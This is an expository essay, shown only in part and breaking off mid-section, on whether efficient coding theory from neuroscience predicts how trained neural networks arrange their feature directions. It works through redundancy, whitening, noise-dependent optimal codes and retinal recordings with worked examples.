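# Does efficient coding theory predict how trained neural networks arrange their features?

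## What efficient coding claims and what a network's features are

Efficient coding is a neuroscience theory of why the senses represent the world as they do. Its central claim is that nerve cells have a limited capacity for signalling, so a good sensory code uses little of it to repeat what other cells already convey. The psychologist Attneave proposed the idea in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (1954), and the physiologist Barlow used information theory to turn it into a hypothesis in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961).

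Efficient coding theory is about brains, but a layer of an artificial neural network is also a set of units with limited capacity. (A unit is one neuron of a brain or one coordinate of a network layer.) Researchers who study trained networks find that many properties of an input, such as "this text mentions December", correspond to directions in a layer's activity. In language models, these directions are often close together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) describes clusters of related features and the months of the year lying in order around a circle. If good codes avoid repetition, one might expect training to push these directions apart. The networks may code badly, or the theory may never have implied that the directions should be far apart. To tell which, it helps to be precise about what the theory describes.

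### Redundancy in bits

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded information theory on an engineering problem, how to reproduce at one point a message selected at another. Part of the theory concerns the savings that the statistical structure of messages makes possible. If a source produces message m with probability p(m), its entropy

H = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

is the average information per message in bits, and no lossless code can use fewer bits on average. The capacity C is the largest entropy the same symbols could carry if nothing constrained their use. Redundancy is the fraction of the capacity that goes unused:

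R = 1 − H/C

Two units that are each on half of the time have four possible joint states, so C is 2 bits. If the units are independent, H is also 2 bits and R is zero. If the second unit always copies the first, only two of the four states occur, so H is 1 bit and half of the capacity is wasted. If they agree 90 per cent of the time, H is about 1.47 bits and R is about 27 per cent. Each unit taken alone looks efficient in all three cases because it carries a full bit, so any waste comes from the dependence between the units.

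A single unit or symbol can be wasteful too. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, imagined a creature whose four DNA bases occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The obvious code spends two binary digits on every base. But the entropy is only 1.75 bits, and a code that gives the commonest base the shortest word (0, 10, 110, 111) gets down to exactly that, a saving of 12.5 per cent. Writing Hᵢ for the entropy of symbol i alone, Atick split redundancy into these two kinds of waste:

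R = [(C − ΣHᵢ) + (ΣHᵢ − H)] / C

The first bracket measures unequal use of the symbols, and the second measures dependence between them. The second is never negative, because the joint entropy H cannot exceed the sum of the separate entropies, and it is zero only when the symbols are independent. In written English, the second bracket is much larger than the first. An alphabet of 26 letters and a blank could carry 4.76 bits per letter. The unequal frequencies of the letters reduce that to 4.03, and the dependence between letters reduces it further to about 1.4. So roughly 15 per cent of the capacity is lost to unequal use and 55 per cent to dependence.

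### Attneave's ink bottle and Barlow's relays

Pictures can be far more redundant than prose. Attneave divided a simple picture of a black ink bottle on a brown desk against a white wall into 4,000 cells. Six people guessed the colour of each cell in turn until they got it right. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but each person made between 13 and 26, mostly where a contour began or changed direction. From this Attneave estimated that the picture held between 34 and 156 bits out of a possible 6,340, and proposed that a major function of perception is "to strip away some of the redundancy of stimulation".

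Barlow asked about the purpose of sensory relays, the stages at which one set of nerve cells passes messages on to another. Relays might pick out a few key stimuli, such as the small moving objects that a frog's eye detects, or they might act as filters that other parts of the nervous system adjust. He spent most of his paper on a third possibility, that relays recode their messages to reduce redundancy while losing comparatively little information. In principle, such a relay discards only what the receiver could work out, unlike a detector for small moving objects, which discards most of its input.

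To make this precise, he assumed a noiseless pathway in which each fibre either fires an impulse or doesn't in each short time slot, a model he admitted was too simple. The number of fibres and slots is fixed, so a relay can vary only the average firing rate. It therefore reduces redundancy by using fewer impulses on average, with none for the most common input and the most for the rarest.

His smallest example has two fibres, A and B, entering a relay and two, X and Y, leaving it. Both inputs fire seldom, and B hardly ever fires without A. Barlow gave no frequencies, but with some invented ones the recoding looks like this:

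| Input | Share of time slots | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 80% | Neither fires |
| A and B | 10% | Y alone |
| A alone | 9% | X alone |
| B alone | 1% | X and Y |

The code is reversible, so it loses no information. The average number of impulses per slot falls from 0.30 to 0.21. By Barlow's formula, in which capacity depends on the firing rate, redundancy falls from about 21 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. The correlation between the two fibres falls from 0.64 at the input to −0.01 at the output. Fibre X now fires exactly when A and B differ, which illustrates Barlow's prediction that a cell's output may correspond to something rather complex in the input.

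Why should dependence between units be a waste at all? *Bayesian efficient coding*, a later extension of the theory, gives the standard modern formulation, in which neurons maximise the mutual information between a stimulus x and a response y:

I(x, y) = H(y) − H(y|x)

The last term is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the stimulus is known. In a noiseless system with a fixed code the stimulus settles the response, so that term is zero and the information sent is simply H(y), the joint entropy of the units. Dependence pulls the joint entropy below the sum of the separate entropies. If the separate entropies stay put, every bit of dependence is a bit that the units could have sent and didn't. (Noise spoils the argument, since some redundancy then helps to tell signal from error, and in 2001 Barlow himself moved the emphasis away from reduction.)

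### Decorrelated, white, independent

Measuring the full dependence among units requires their joint distribution, and the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of units. Measuring correlation requires only pairs of units, so the theory's best-known prediction is about correlation. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* states this prediction as the retina should decorrelate its output, at least as far as noise permits. This is a weaker requirement than Barlow's hypothesis.

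*Decorrelation* makes the covariance between every two different units zero. *Whitening* also gives every unit the same variance, conventionally 1, so that the covariance matrix is the identity and activity varies equally in every direction. *Statistical independence* requires the probability of any joint state to equal the product of the separate probabilities, so knowing one unit's activity gives no information about the others. Independent units are always uncorrelated, but uncorrelated units can still be dependent. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) give an example in *Independent Component Analysis* that can be checked by hand.

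Whitened units can still be redundant. Suppose two units take the joint values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. Their means are zero and their product is always zero, so their covariance is zero. Their variances are equal, so the pair is white up to a common scale factor. But the units are still dependent, since the second must be 0 whenever the first is 1. Each unit has an entropy of 1.5 bits, for a total of 3, while the pair has a joint entropy of 2 bits, so 1 bit of redundancy remains after whitening.

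Now rotate the four points by 45 degrees. They land on the corners of a square, each unit takes two values with equal probability, and neither gives any clue to the other. The redundancy due to dependence has gone. Yet the data were white before the rotation and are white after it, and no measurement of covariance can distinguish the two cases. This is general: rotating white data leaves them white, which is why, as Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, point out, there are infinitely many ways to whiten the same data. Picking the rotation that makes the units independent takes information beyond the covariance, and Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, builds the whole method around that division of labour. (For jointly Gaussian activity the problem disappears, because uncorrelated Gaussian units are independent.)

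### Features as directions

The other half of the vocabulary comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the internal activity of trained networks represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, start from the idea that a layer represents features linearly. Write h for the list of activities of the layer's m units, and f₁, …, fₙ for the values of n features on a given input. Then

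h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where wᵢ is the *feature direction* of feature i, the vector that the feature adds to the layer's activity when it is present. The feature may be a complicated function of the input. Only the step from feature values to activity is linear, and in real networks the equation is an approximation with a good deal of evidence behind it.

If the feature directions are the columns of a matrix W, the entry in row i and column j of WᵀW is the inner product wᵢ·wⱼ. Dividing it by the product of the two vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Features *cluster* when their directions have positive cosines, and *spread* when the cosines are near zero or negative.

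If a layer has at least as many units as features, every feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others. If it has fewer units (a *bottleneck*), some directions have to overlap. *Superposition* is the use of this overlap to represent more features than there are units. There is a lot of room for it because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. Prieto and colleagues also require that some decoder recover each feature to within a small error, which sensibly excludes layers that have lost the information. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives a definition closer to Shannon's. It estimates from the entropy of the features' activity how many units a lossless code would need, and says that a layer is in superposition when it has fewer.

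The price of overlap is *interference*. The simplest way to read feature i off the layer is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ:

wᵢ·h = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the signal, and the sum is what the other active features contribute. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart, so the cosine between them is 0.5. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readout of the second is 0.5 even though the second is absent.

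With two features, a network can avoid this interference without changing w₁ or w₂. The *readout direction*, the vector used to recover a feature, need not equal the feature direction, so a readout for the second feature can be perpendicular to w₁ and pick up nothing from the first. When there are more features than units, no set of linear readouts can do this for every feature at once. A network can then remove small errors with a non-linear step such as a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Interference can also be useful when features are correlated. If the two features nearly always occur together, the extra 0.5 shifts the readout in the correct direction. Prieto and colleagues call such interference constructive.

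### Correlated units and neighbouring directions

Efficient coding, in the form people usually test, concerns correlations between units, while feature geometry concerns angles between feature directions. These quantities come from different matrices, so a code that decorrelates its units doesn't necessarily spread out its features. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, the covariance matrix of the units is WΣWᵀ, with one row per unit. The geometry is given by WᵀW, which has one row per feature and in which Σ does not appear.

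A layer's units can be decorrelated without changing the angles between its features. Rotating the layer's activity turns all the feature directions together, so the angles between them stay the same, as Elhage and colleagues note for their own model. Rotation does change the correlations between units, and a rotation that aligns the units with the principal components of the activity (the perpendicular directions along which it varies most, next most and so on) removes them entirely. So any layer, whether its features are clustered or spread out, has a fully decorrelated version with the same angles. Whitening also stretches some axes relative to others, which changes the angles.

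An even smaller case makes the point without any matrices. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and give the layer a single unit. If the decoder is linear, the best the unit can do is carry the first principal component:

h = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

This keeps 90 per cent of the total variance. Estimating both features as (f₁ + f₂)/2 leaves a total squared error of 0.2. If the unit carried only f₁, f₁ would have no error, but the best linear estimate of f₂ would have a squared error of 0.36. Small trained networks behave in the same way. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network room for only one of two correlated features, it kept their principal component.

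Is this code decorrelated? Trivially, because there is no second unit for the first to correlate with. Rescale it to variance 1 and it is white as well. But f₁ and f₂ both enter the layer with the weight 1/√2, so their feature directions are identical and their cosine is 1. They are as clustered as two features can be, in a code with nothing left to decorrelate. (With a correlation of −0.8 the best code would be the difference of the two features, and the cosine would be −1.)

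If the same two features have one unit each, their directions are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0, so the features are spread. The units have a correlation of 0.8 because they copy the features. Treating spread directions as a sign of a decorrelated code would therefore give the wrong answer in both cases.

Efficient coding may still have consequences for geometry. The one-unit code clustered its features because they were correlated and there was too little room for both. Given the correlations between features, the number of units and the noise, does the theory imply when feature directions should cluster and when they should spread? If so, can someone tell from the angles alone whether a trained network's representation is good?

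## What the mathematics predicts about the angle between correlated features

With only two features, the link between efficient coding and geometry is short enough to work out by hand. Take f₁ and f₂ with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, and give the layer at least two units. The trick is to describe the pair by its sum and its difference:

s = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and d = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

These components are uncorrelated, with variances 1 + r and 1 − r. If r is positive, the sum varies more than the difference, because the features tend to rise and fall together. May and Zhaoping use the same step for vision with two eyes in *Li and Atick’s theory of efficient binocular coding*, where f₁ and f₂ are the brightness of matching points in the left and right images. The step makes the problem easier because one can choose the gain on each component (the factor that multiplies it) separately.

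### From gains to angles

Suppose a code multiplies the sum by a and the difference by b, and sends them along two perpendicular axes of the layer's activity. Both features add a/√2 along the sum's axis. Along the difference's axis f₁ adds b/√2 and f₂ adds −b/√2. So the feature directions are

w₁ = (a, b)/√2 and w₂ = (a, −b)/√2

Their inner product is (a² − b²)/2, and each has a squared length of (a² + b²)/2. The cosine of the angle θ between them is therefore

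cos θ = (a² − b²)/(a² + b²)

The angle between the two features' directions depends only on the ratio of the gains on their sum and difference. The directions are perpendicular when the gains are equal, closer together when the sum has more gain, and farther apart when the difference has more. May and Zhaoping found the same pattern in a neuron's receptive fields for the two eyes. When they drew the fields as vectors, the angle between them was under 90° if the sum had the larger gain and over 90° if the difference did.

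Whitening gives both components the same variance after the gains, so a² is proportional to 1/(1 + r) and b² to 1/(1 − r). Substituting these into the formula leaves

cos θ = −r

Positively correlated features end up more than 90° apart. The angle grows with the correlation and is about 127° at r = 0.6. This is the strongest argument for reading efficient coding as a theory of spread-out features, but it depends on whitening being the right strategy.

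### Reconstruction with noisy units

Doi and Lewicki (2014), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Population Coding for Sensory Systems*, look for the linear code that minimizes the squared error of the best linear reconstruction of a signal when the units themselves are noisy. They fix the total variance of the encoded signal, because a code with unlimited gain could make any amount of noise negligible. Their full model also includes noise and blur in the input, but the two-feature case is clearest without either.

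Let each unit have noise of variance 1, and let p be the signal variance, or power, that the code spends on a component whose original variance is λ. The best linear reconstruction of that component has a squared error of

λ/(1 + p)

A little more power reduces this error at the rate λ/(1 + p)². At the optimum the rate must be the same for both components, since otherwise moving power from one to the other would help. That makes 1 + p proportional to √λ, so

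p = c√λ − 1

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The constant c is whatever makes the powers add up to the budget S, which is the total signal variance divided by the noise variance of one unit. Since the code multiplies a component of variance λ by its gain, the squared gains are a² = p₊/(1 + r) and b² = p₋/(1 − r), where p₊ is the power on the sum and p₋ the power on the difference.

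For r = 0.6 the variances are 1.6 and 0.4, and √1.6 happens to be exactly twice √0.4. Once both components receive power, p₊ = (2S + 1)/3 and p₋ = (S − 1)/3, which gives

cos θ = (5 − 2S)/(6S − 3)

The angles in the table come from applying Doi and Lewicki's objective function to the two features. Doi and Lewicki published no angles of this kind. The errors are percentages of the features' total variance.

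| S | Power on sum and difference | Cosine | Angle | Error of best code | Error if whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0° | 60% | 66.7% |
| 1.5 | 1.33 and 0.17 | 0.33 | 70.5° | 51.4% | 57.1% |
| 2.5 | 2 and 0.5 | 0 | 90° | 40% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 7 and 3 | −0.26 | 105° | 15% | 16.7% |

Up to S = 1, the best code does not encode the difference between the two features and gives both the same direction. As S increases further, the angle between them grows, passing 90° at S = 2.5 and approaching 109.5°, well below the 127° that whitening gives. The same cost function, applied to the same pair of features, can therefore predict anything from identical directions to an angle wider than 90°, depending on the noise.

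The limit of 109.5° comes from what Doi and Lewicki call half-whitening. When power is plentiful, p is roughly proportional to √λ, so a variance ratio of 4 to 1 in the features becomes 2 to 1 in the layer, whereas whitening would make it 1 to 1. Keeping some of the inequality is better because the sum contributes more of the total variance, so the same proportional error in it adds more to the total error.

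Stronger correlations delay the opening. The directions coincide up to S = √((1 + r)/(1 − r)) − 1 and become perpendicular at S = 2/√(1 − r²). For r = 0.3 these points are 0.36 and 2.1, and the angle never exceeds 99°. For r = 0.9 they are 3.4 and 4.6, and the limit is 129°. (A negative r reverses the sign of every cosine, so features that tend to exclude each other start out in opposite directions.)

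Doi, Balcan and Lewicki, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Robust Coding over Noisy Overcomplete Channels*, had already solved the two-component problem for any number of units. They found the point at which a code starts to represent the weaker component, and for r = 0.6 their formula also gives S = 1. Their worked example has variances of 1.87 and 0.13, which correspond to a correlation of 0.87. When each unit's signal was only as strong as its noise, two units carried only the stronger component, but three also carried the weaker one. The angle between the feature directions is 0° with two units, 49° with three and 113° with eight. Adding units with the same signal-to-noise ratio raises S, so a wider layer should spread its features more.

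At S = 2.5 the perpendicular code has an error of 40 per cent. Putting all the power on the sum, which makes the directions identical, raises that to 42.9 per cent, and whitening raises it to 44.4 per cent. Any angle from 0° to 127° gives an error within five percentage points of the best. At S = 10 identical directions give an error of 27.3 per cent, well above the minimum of 15 per cent, but the perpendicular code gives 15.6 per cent. A system could therefore come very close to the minimum error with an angle some way from the predicted one. With no noise, all angles between distinct directions are equally good, because any two such directions allow perfect reconstruction.

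### Maximising information instead

Efficient coding theorists often start from information instead of squared error, and this changes the answer. For Gaussian signals a component with power p transmits

½ log₂(1 + p)

bits, and its original variance λ doesn't appear. The logarithm has diminishing returns, so the best use of a fixed budget is to split it equally. That is whitening, and it is optimal at every S. Doi and colleagues proved this for Gaussian data with as many units as components and a fixed signal-to-noise ratio in each unit.

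At S = 1, maximizing information and minimizing reconstruction error favour different codes. Whitening transmits 0.585 bits, compared with 0.5 for the code that carries only the sum, but its reconstruction error is 66.7 per cent, compared with 60. Learning a little about the difference adds as many bits as learning a little about the sum, but it removes less error because the difference varies less. With the same features, units and noise, maximizing information puts the directions 127° apart, while minimizing error makes them identical.

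This holds only when the input is noiseless. If the features are noisy, amplifying a weak component amplifies its noise too. In *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing* (1990), Atick and Redlich proposed that early vision reduces a generalised form of redundancy while preserving a set amount of information. Without noise, their proposal is equivalent to Barlow's hypothesis, but with noise it leads to very different codes. In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (1992), they argued that the retina whitens its input only as far as it can while still suppressing input noise.

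In May and Zhaoping's solution, the best gain for a component depends on the product of a smoothing factor, which grows with the component's signal-to-noise ratio, and a decorrelating factor, which shrinks with it. When the input is much stronger than its noise, the decorrelating factor dominates and weak components receive more gain. They receive less when the input is weak, because smoothing dominates, and none at all if their information doesn't justify the energy it takes.

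Input noise can make the angle much smaller. If each of the two features with r = 0.6 arrives with independent noise as strong as the feature itself, and the transmitted input noise counts toward the power budget, the most informative code has an angle of about 76° at S = 2.5, compared with 127° for clean input. The angle is 85° at S = 10 and never exceeds 88°, however much power is available.

The choice of resource constraint can matter as much as the choice of objective. In *Diversity of efficient coding solutions for a population of noisy linear neurons*, Doi compared two constraints on codes that maximise information. One limits the variance of the responses, roughly the energy used for signalling, and the other limits the squared weights, roughly the strength of the connections. When input noise was low, components of intermediate strength received the most gain under the response constraint,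 while the strongest components received the most under the weight constraint.

For two features with clean input, the weight cost has a simple solution. If the squared gains must add up to G, the best choice is

a² − b² = 2r/(1 − r²)

whenever G is larger than that, and otherwise all the gain goes to the sum. The cosine is therefore 2r/((1 − r²)G). It is positive for any positive r and only approaches zero as G grows, so correlated features cluster to some degree at every budget. Minimising squared error under the same constraint gives exactly the same code, so the disagreement between the two goals vanishes. At r = 0.6 and G = 5, S comes to about 6.1 and the angle is 68°. A fixed response variance with the same S would put the directions 102° apart for the smallest error, or 127° apart for the most information.

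It is therefore hard to defend the general claim that efficient coding predicts spread features, because the theory predicts this for some combinations of goal and budget and the opposite for others. A penalty on large weights is also a realistic assumption, since machine learning engineers often use one during training.

### Rotation changes the units and leaves the angles

None of these codes determines what each unit does. Rotating a code preserves the angles between features, and if the units' noise is independent and equally strong, it also preserves the total signal power, the reconstruction error and the information. May and Zhaoping stress that decorrelation by rotation therefore doesn't make a code more efficient in this theory. It is useful because it makes the best gains easy to find.

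Take the best code for squared error at S = 10. One version has a unit for the sum, with signal variance 7, and a unit for the difference, with signal variance 3. Their signals are uncorrelated. Rotating the activity by 45 degrees gives two units with equal variances of 5 and a covariance of 2, so their correlation is 0.4. In terms of the features, these two units carry

2.42 f₁ − 0.32 f₂ and −0.32 f₁ + 2.42 f₂

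Both versions have feature directions 105° apart, even though the units in the second are positively correlated.

Other considerations can determine which version a system uses. Doi and Lewicki mostly require every unit to have the same variance, which selects the correlated version for this pair and doesn't change the minimum error. May and Zhaoping describe an argument that the 45-degree rotation may need the fewest connections because it changes the input least. This rotation also makes the weights easier to interpret. At S = 10, each unit mostly follows one feature and subtracts a little of the other. At S = 1.5, each unit instead adds the two features, with weights of 0.78 and 0.13.

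Because the optimum is free to rotate, it doesn't determine the receptive fields of single cells, even though the theory is best known for predicting them. Once someone has specified the goal, the budget and the noise, the optimum does determine the angles between feature directions. On this point, those angles are a better target for the theory than the tuning of single units, although the theorists had little reason to look at them.

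### Feature directions and readout directions

Experimenters rarely observe feature directions directly. Many methods train a linear decoder to recover the feature, which gives a readout direction. For two correlated features, measuring readout directions instead of feature directions can reverse the result.

Start with a whitened code that is invertible and free of noise. Whitening makes WΣWᵀ the identity, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, and it follows that WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. For two features with correlation r, the inverse has off-diagonal entries of the opposite sign, which is where the cosine of −r comes from. To recover the features exactly, the decoder must apply W⁻¹, whose rows are the readout directions. Their inner products form the matrix

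W⁻¹(W⁻¹)ᵀ = (WᵀW)⁻¹ = Σ

so the cosine between them is +r. At r = 0.6 the feature directions are 127° apart and the readout directions are 53° apart, in the same layer. An author who measured the feature directions could report that the network spreads related features, and an author who measured the readouts could report that it clusters them. Both would be right about what they measured.

The reversal occurs because a readout free of interference is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. If the feature directions are more than 90° apart, the readouts must therefore be less than 90° apart.

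With noise, the best linear readout no longer cancels interference completely, since doing so can amplify the noise. In the whitened code the cosine of the readouts stays at +r all the same. In the code with the smallest squared error it is

(p₊ − p₋)/(p₊ + p₋)

which for r = 0.6 falls from 1 at S = 1 to 0.6 at S = 2.5 and 0.4 at S = 10. The readouts of positively correlated features are less than 90° apart at every noise level, while the feature directions go from 0° to nearly 110°. So finding that decoders for two related features point in similar directions says very little about which of these codes a system uses.

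Doi and Lewicki show a similar contrast in their model of the retina. The encoding filters, which describe the input that each unit responds to, have a positive centre and a negative surround. The decoding filters, which describe what each unit adds to the reconstruction, are smooth positive bumps without a surround. (Their filters belong to units, so they are rows of W and columns of the decoder. Feature directions are columns of W, but the distinction fades when the code changes its input as little as possible, because W is then symmetric.)

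### Larger groups of features

Most of this carries over to more than two features. The principal components replace the sum and the difference, and the rule p = c√λ − 1 applies to each component. Features that differ only along components with no power have the same direction. A bottleneck has this effect even without noise, because a linear code with m units can carry at most m components.

Under whitening, WᵀW is still Σ⁻¹, and the scaled off-diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹ are the partial correlations with their signs reversed. The partial correlation between two variables is the correlation that remains after allowing for all the others. Whitening therefore pushes two features apart only to the extent that the other features don't account for their correlation. If a third feature explains the whole correlation between them, their directions are perpendicular.

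This makes the predicted spread hard to see in a large group. Take n features in which every pair has correlation r. The cosine between any two whitened directions is

−r/(1 + (n − 2)r)

With r = 0.6, the predicted angle between features is 127° when there are two but only 96° when there are ten, because many directions can't all be far more than 90° from one another.

Clustering has no such limit. For ten features with r = 0.6, the code with the smallest squared error gives all of them the same direction up to S = 3. They become perpendicular at S = 6.25, and the angle between them never exceeds about 95°. So in a large group of equally correlated features, one could easily detect the clustering predicted under heavy noise, but the spread predicted under light noise would be hard to distinguish from perpendicularity.

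Doi adds that when units are noisy, the best code can be redundant even if it has fewer units than input dimensions. In simulations with 100 input dimensions, a code could use additional units either to represent more dimensions or to repeat ones it already represented. Noisier units shifted the balance towards repetition, including in populations of fewer than 100 units.

### A model retina

Doi and Lewicki compared whitening with their best code on simulated images of 121 by 121 pixels with the statistics of natural scenes. They blurred the images as the human eye does 30 degrees away from the centre of gaze, and added noise to mimic light receptors in conditions from dark to bright. The units were noisy too, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, so each could carry about 1.7 bits. One version had a unit for every pixel, like the centre of the retina, and another had a unit for every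 16 pixels, like the periphery.

When the receptor noise was as strong as the signal (0 decibels), the reconstruction errors were:

| Pixels per unit | Whitening | Best code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 31.4% |
| 16 | 42.9% | 38.3% |

The blurred and noisy input already had an error of 73.0 per cent, so the whitened code with a unit for every pixel made the picture worse than no processing would have. Whitening makes the faint, fine detail in natural images as strong as everything else, and under these conditions most of what it amplifies is noise. The best code drops the finest detail and uses its power for the coarse structure. Whitening did much better with 915 units than with 14,641, because with so few units it could carry only the strongest components, which kept it from wasting power on the noisiest ones.

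These figures should be treated with care as evidence against whitening, because most of the gap between 82.0 and 31.4 comes from input noise, which the whitening model ignores by construction. In the two-feature case without input noise, whitening had only about 11 per cent more error than the best code at S = 2.5. Atick and Redlich had already argued for limiting whitening to suppress input noise, so the comparison is with a simpler rule than the one they proposed. The comparison does show that removing redundancy can increase a code's error even in a model with a severe bottleneck.

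The model also predicts how cells should adapt. In dim light neighbouring receptive fields should grow and overlap, so that cells average over the same patch and repeat one another. Going from the brightest to the darkest condition, the number of light receptors in a field's centre rose by 780 per cent at the centre of the model retina but by only 25 per cent in the periphery, where each cell pools many receptors anyway. (Whether real retinas reduce redundancy this way is a question for recordings.)

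The objective again did not determine the receptive fields, because rotating an optimal code leaves it optimal. Doi and Lewicki got unstructured fields from an arbitrary optimal solution. Adding a preference for sparse responses produced oriented filters like those of visual cortex, and only a preference for spatially compact fields produced the centre-surround fields of retinal cells. All of these codes have the same reconstruction error and, up to small numerical differences, the same angles between pixels.

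### Neurons that fire or stay silent

Everything so far concerns linear codes, and real neurons fire discrete spikes. Tkačik, Prentice and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal population coding by noisy spiking neurons*, asked how such neurons should influence one another to transmit the most information. In their model each neuron is in one of two states, σᵢ = 1 for firing and −1 for silence, and receives an input hᵢ. The probability of a joint response is proportional to

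exp{β[Σ(hᵢ⁰ + hᵢ)σᵢ + ½ΣJᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ]}

where hᵢ⁰ is a fixed tendency to fire and β measures how reliable the neurons are. A positive coupling Jᵢⱼ makes two neurons more likely to respond alike, and a negative one makes them more likely to differ. The researchers varied the reliability and the correlation between the inputs, and searched for the couplings that maximised information.

When the neurons were unreliable, the best couplings had the same sign as the input correlations, so the network amplified those correlations. When the neurons were reliable, the best couplings depended on the type of input. For Gaussian inputs, the couplings reversed sign and the network decorrelated. In the two-neuron case, this switch happened near β = 1. For binary inputs, the couplings shrank towards zero as reliability rose, and decorrelation was never the best strategy.

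The difference is due to capacity. Two reliable binary neurons can transmit two binary inputs completely by copying them, whatever the correlation, so removing the correlation gains nothing. A Gaussian input can take any value, which binary neurons can't fully convey, so every repeated bit takes the place of a new one. Tkačik and colleagues suggest that decorrelation never helps if the input's entropy is no larger than the maximum entropy of the output. Redundancy in the input would therefore not be a sufficient reason to remove it, even with very little noise.

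Networks of ten neurons behaved much like networks of two. With Gaussian inputs, the best couplings nearly doubled the information at low reliability but added only about 10 per cent at high reliability. The unreliable networks also grouped their responses into basins, sets of similar firing patterns that all represented the same stimulus. When a neuron misfired, the response usually stayed in the same basin, so the redundancy acted as a form of error correction.

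Couplings between units aren't angles between features, but for two neurons and weak inputs the model connects them. The sensitivity of one neuron's average response to the other's input is β times the covariance between the neurons. If each fires half of the time, as it does in the best two-neuron networks, that covariance is tanh(βJ) and each neuron's variance is 1. A small input to the first neuron therefore moves the average activity along (1, tanh βJ), and a small input to the second moves it along (tanh βJ, 1). The cosine between these directions is

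tanh(2βJ)

which has the same sign as J. So in this regime the couplings that enhance correlation also cluster the two inputs' directions, and those that oppose it spread them. The switch from clustering to spreading as noise falls isn't peculiar to linear units or to squared error.

Röth, Shao and Gjorgjieva (2021), in *Efficient population coding depends on stimulus convergence and source of noise*, found a related switch in neurons that respond to the same stimulus and differ only in their firing thresholds. The best arrangement gives each neuron its own threshold when noise is low and all neurons the same threshold when noise is high. In between, the best number of distinct thresholds changes at critical noise levels, much as the two feature directions separate only once S passes 1.

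### Where the noise enters

The location of noise can matter as much as its strength. In *How Do Efficient Coding Strategies Depend on Origins of Noise*, Brinkman, Weber and colleagues (2016) modelled a neuron with noise before, during and after its main non-linear step, and compared cases with the same overall signal-to-noise ratio. A shallow response curve was best for noise before the step, because that noise widens the range of inputs the neuron must cover, while a steep curve was best for noise after it, because the neuron can't reduce that noise and needs a steeper curve to raise the signal above it. A researcher whose model puts the noise at the wrong stage could therefore judge an efficient circuit to be inefficient.

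Brinkman and colleagues then gave one stimulus to two channels. If noise arose before the non-linear step and was independent in the two channels, the channels should cover the same range, so that averaging their outputs reduces the noise. If the channels shared that noise, averaging didn't help and they should cover different ranges. The paper left the case of correlated but non-identical stimuli for later work, so its results don't directly give an angle between two features.

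Their result about noise after the step is relevant to angles. When that noise was positively correlated across the channels, the best pair usually had opposite responses, with one channel's activity rising as the stimulus grew and the other's falling. Subtracting one channel from the other then cancels the shared noise. If the noise is negatively correlated, the two channels should usually respond in the same direction, so that adding them cancels it.

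With correlated noise of this kind, the code can no longer be rotated freely, because some directions of activity are less noisy than others and the code should send its strongest component along the least noisy one. The correlation also changes the best angle between features. In the two-feature example at S = 2.5, perpendicular directions minimised squared error when the noise in the two units was independent. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5 and the same variance, the best angle becomes 96° and the error falls from 40 to 31 per cent. The features, units and power are the same in both cases, so predicting the angle requires knowing the structure of the noise as well as the feature correlations and the number of units.

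## What recordings from retina and cortex found

Shannon's measure of redundancy is hard to apply to real neurons because it depends on their capacity, and nobody knows the full set of messages a neuron could send. Experimenters therefore tend to measure the correlation between two cells' firing, or else their *fractional redundancy*. If one cell conveys I₁ bits about the stimulus, another conveys I₂, and the two together convey I₁₂, the fractional redundancy is

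(I₁ + I₂ − I₁₂)/min(I₁, I₂)

This measure is 0 if the cells convey independent information and 1 if one cell adds nothing to what the other conveys. It measures only the waste due to dependence between cells, not any waste within each cell.

Most tests have used the retina. An isolated piece of retina keeps working for hours, so an experimenter can project pictures onto it while an array of electrodes records dozens of *ganglion cells*, whose fibres form the optic nerve.

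### Where retinal decorrelation comes from

Light in the centre of a typical ganglion cell's receptive field has the opposite effect to light in the surrounding ring. The cell therefore signals how a patch differs from its surroundings, which is roughly what a decorrelating filter should do with natural images when there is little noise. The theory also matched measurements of human contrast sensitivity, but these depend on every stage of vision, not only the retina, so they can't show whether ganglion cells' responses are decorrelated.

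In recordings from salamander retina, the ganglion cells' firing was indeed less correlated than the matching points of the stimulus, a bright random flicker with the long-range correlations of natural scenes. At a separation of 300 micrometres, the retina removed 92 per cent of the correlation that receptive-field centres alone would have left. The surround accounted for only about a quarter of that reduction. Non-linear steps, mainly a high threshold for firing, accounted for about 60 per cent, and random trial-to-trial variation for the other 15.

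A threshold weakens the correlation between two signals because signals that vary together don't always cross it together. Suppose two Gaussian signals have a correlation of 0.6, and each drives a cell that fires only when the signal is in the top 5.5 per cent of its values. The correlation between the cells' outputs is then about 0.28. If the signals have a correlation of −0.6, the correlation between the outputs is only −0.06, because both cells are silent most of the time.

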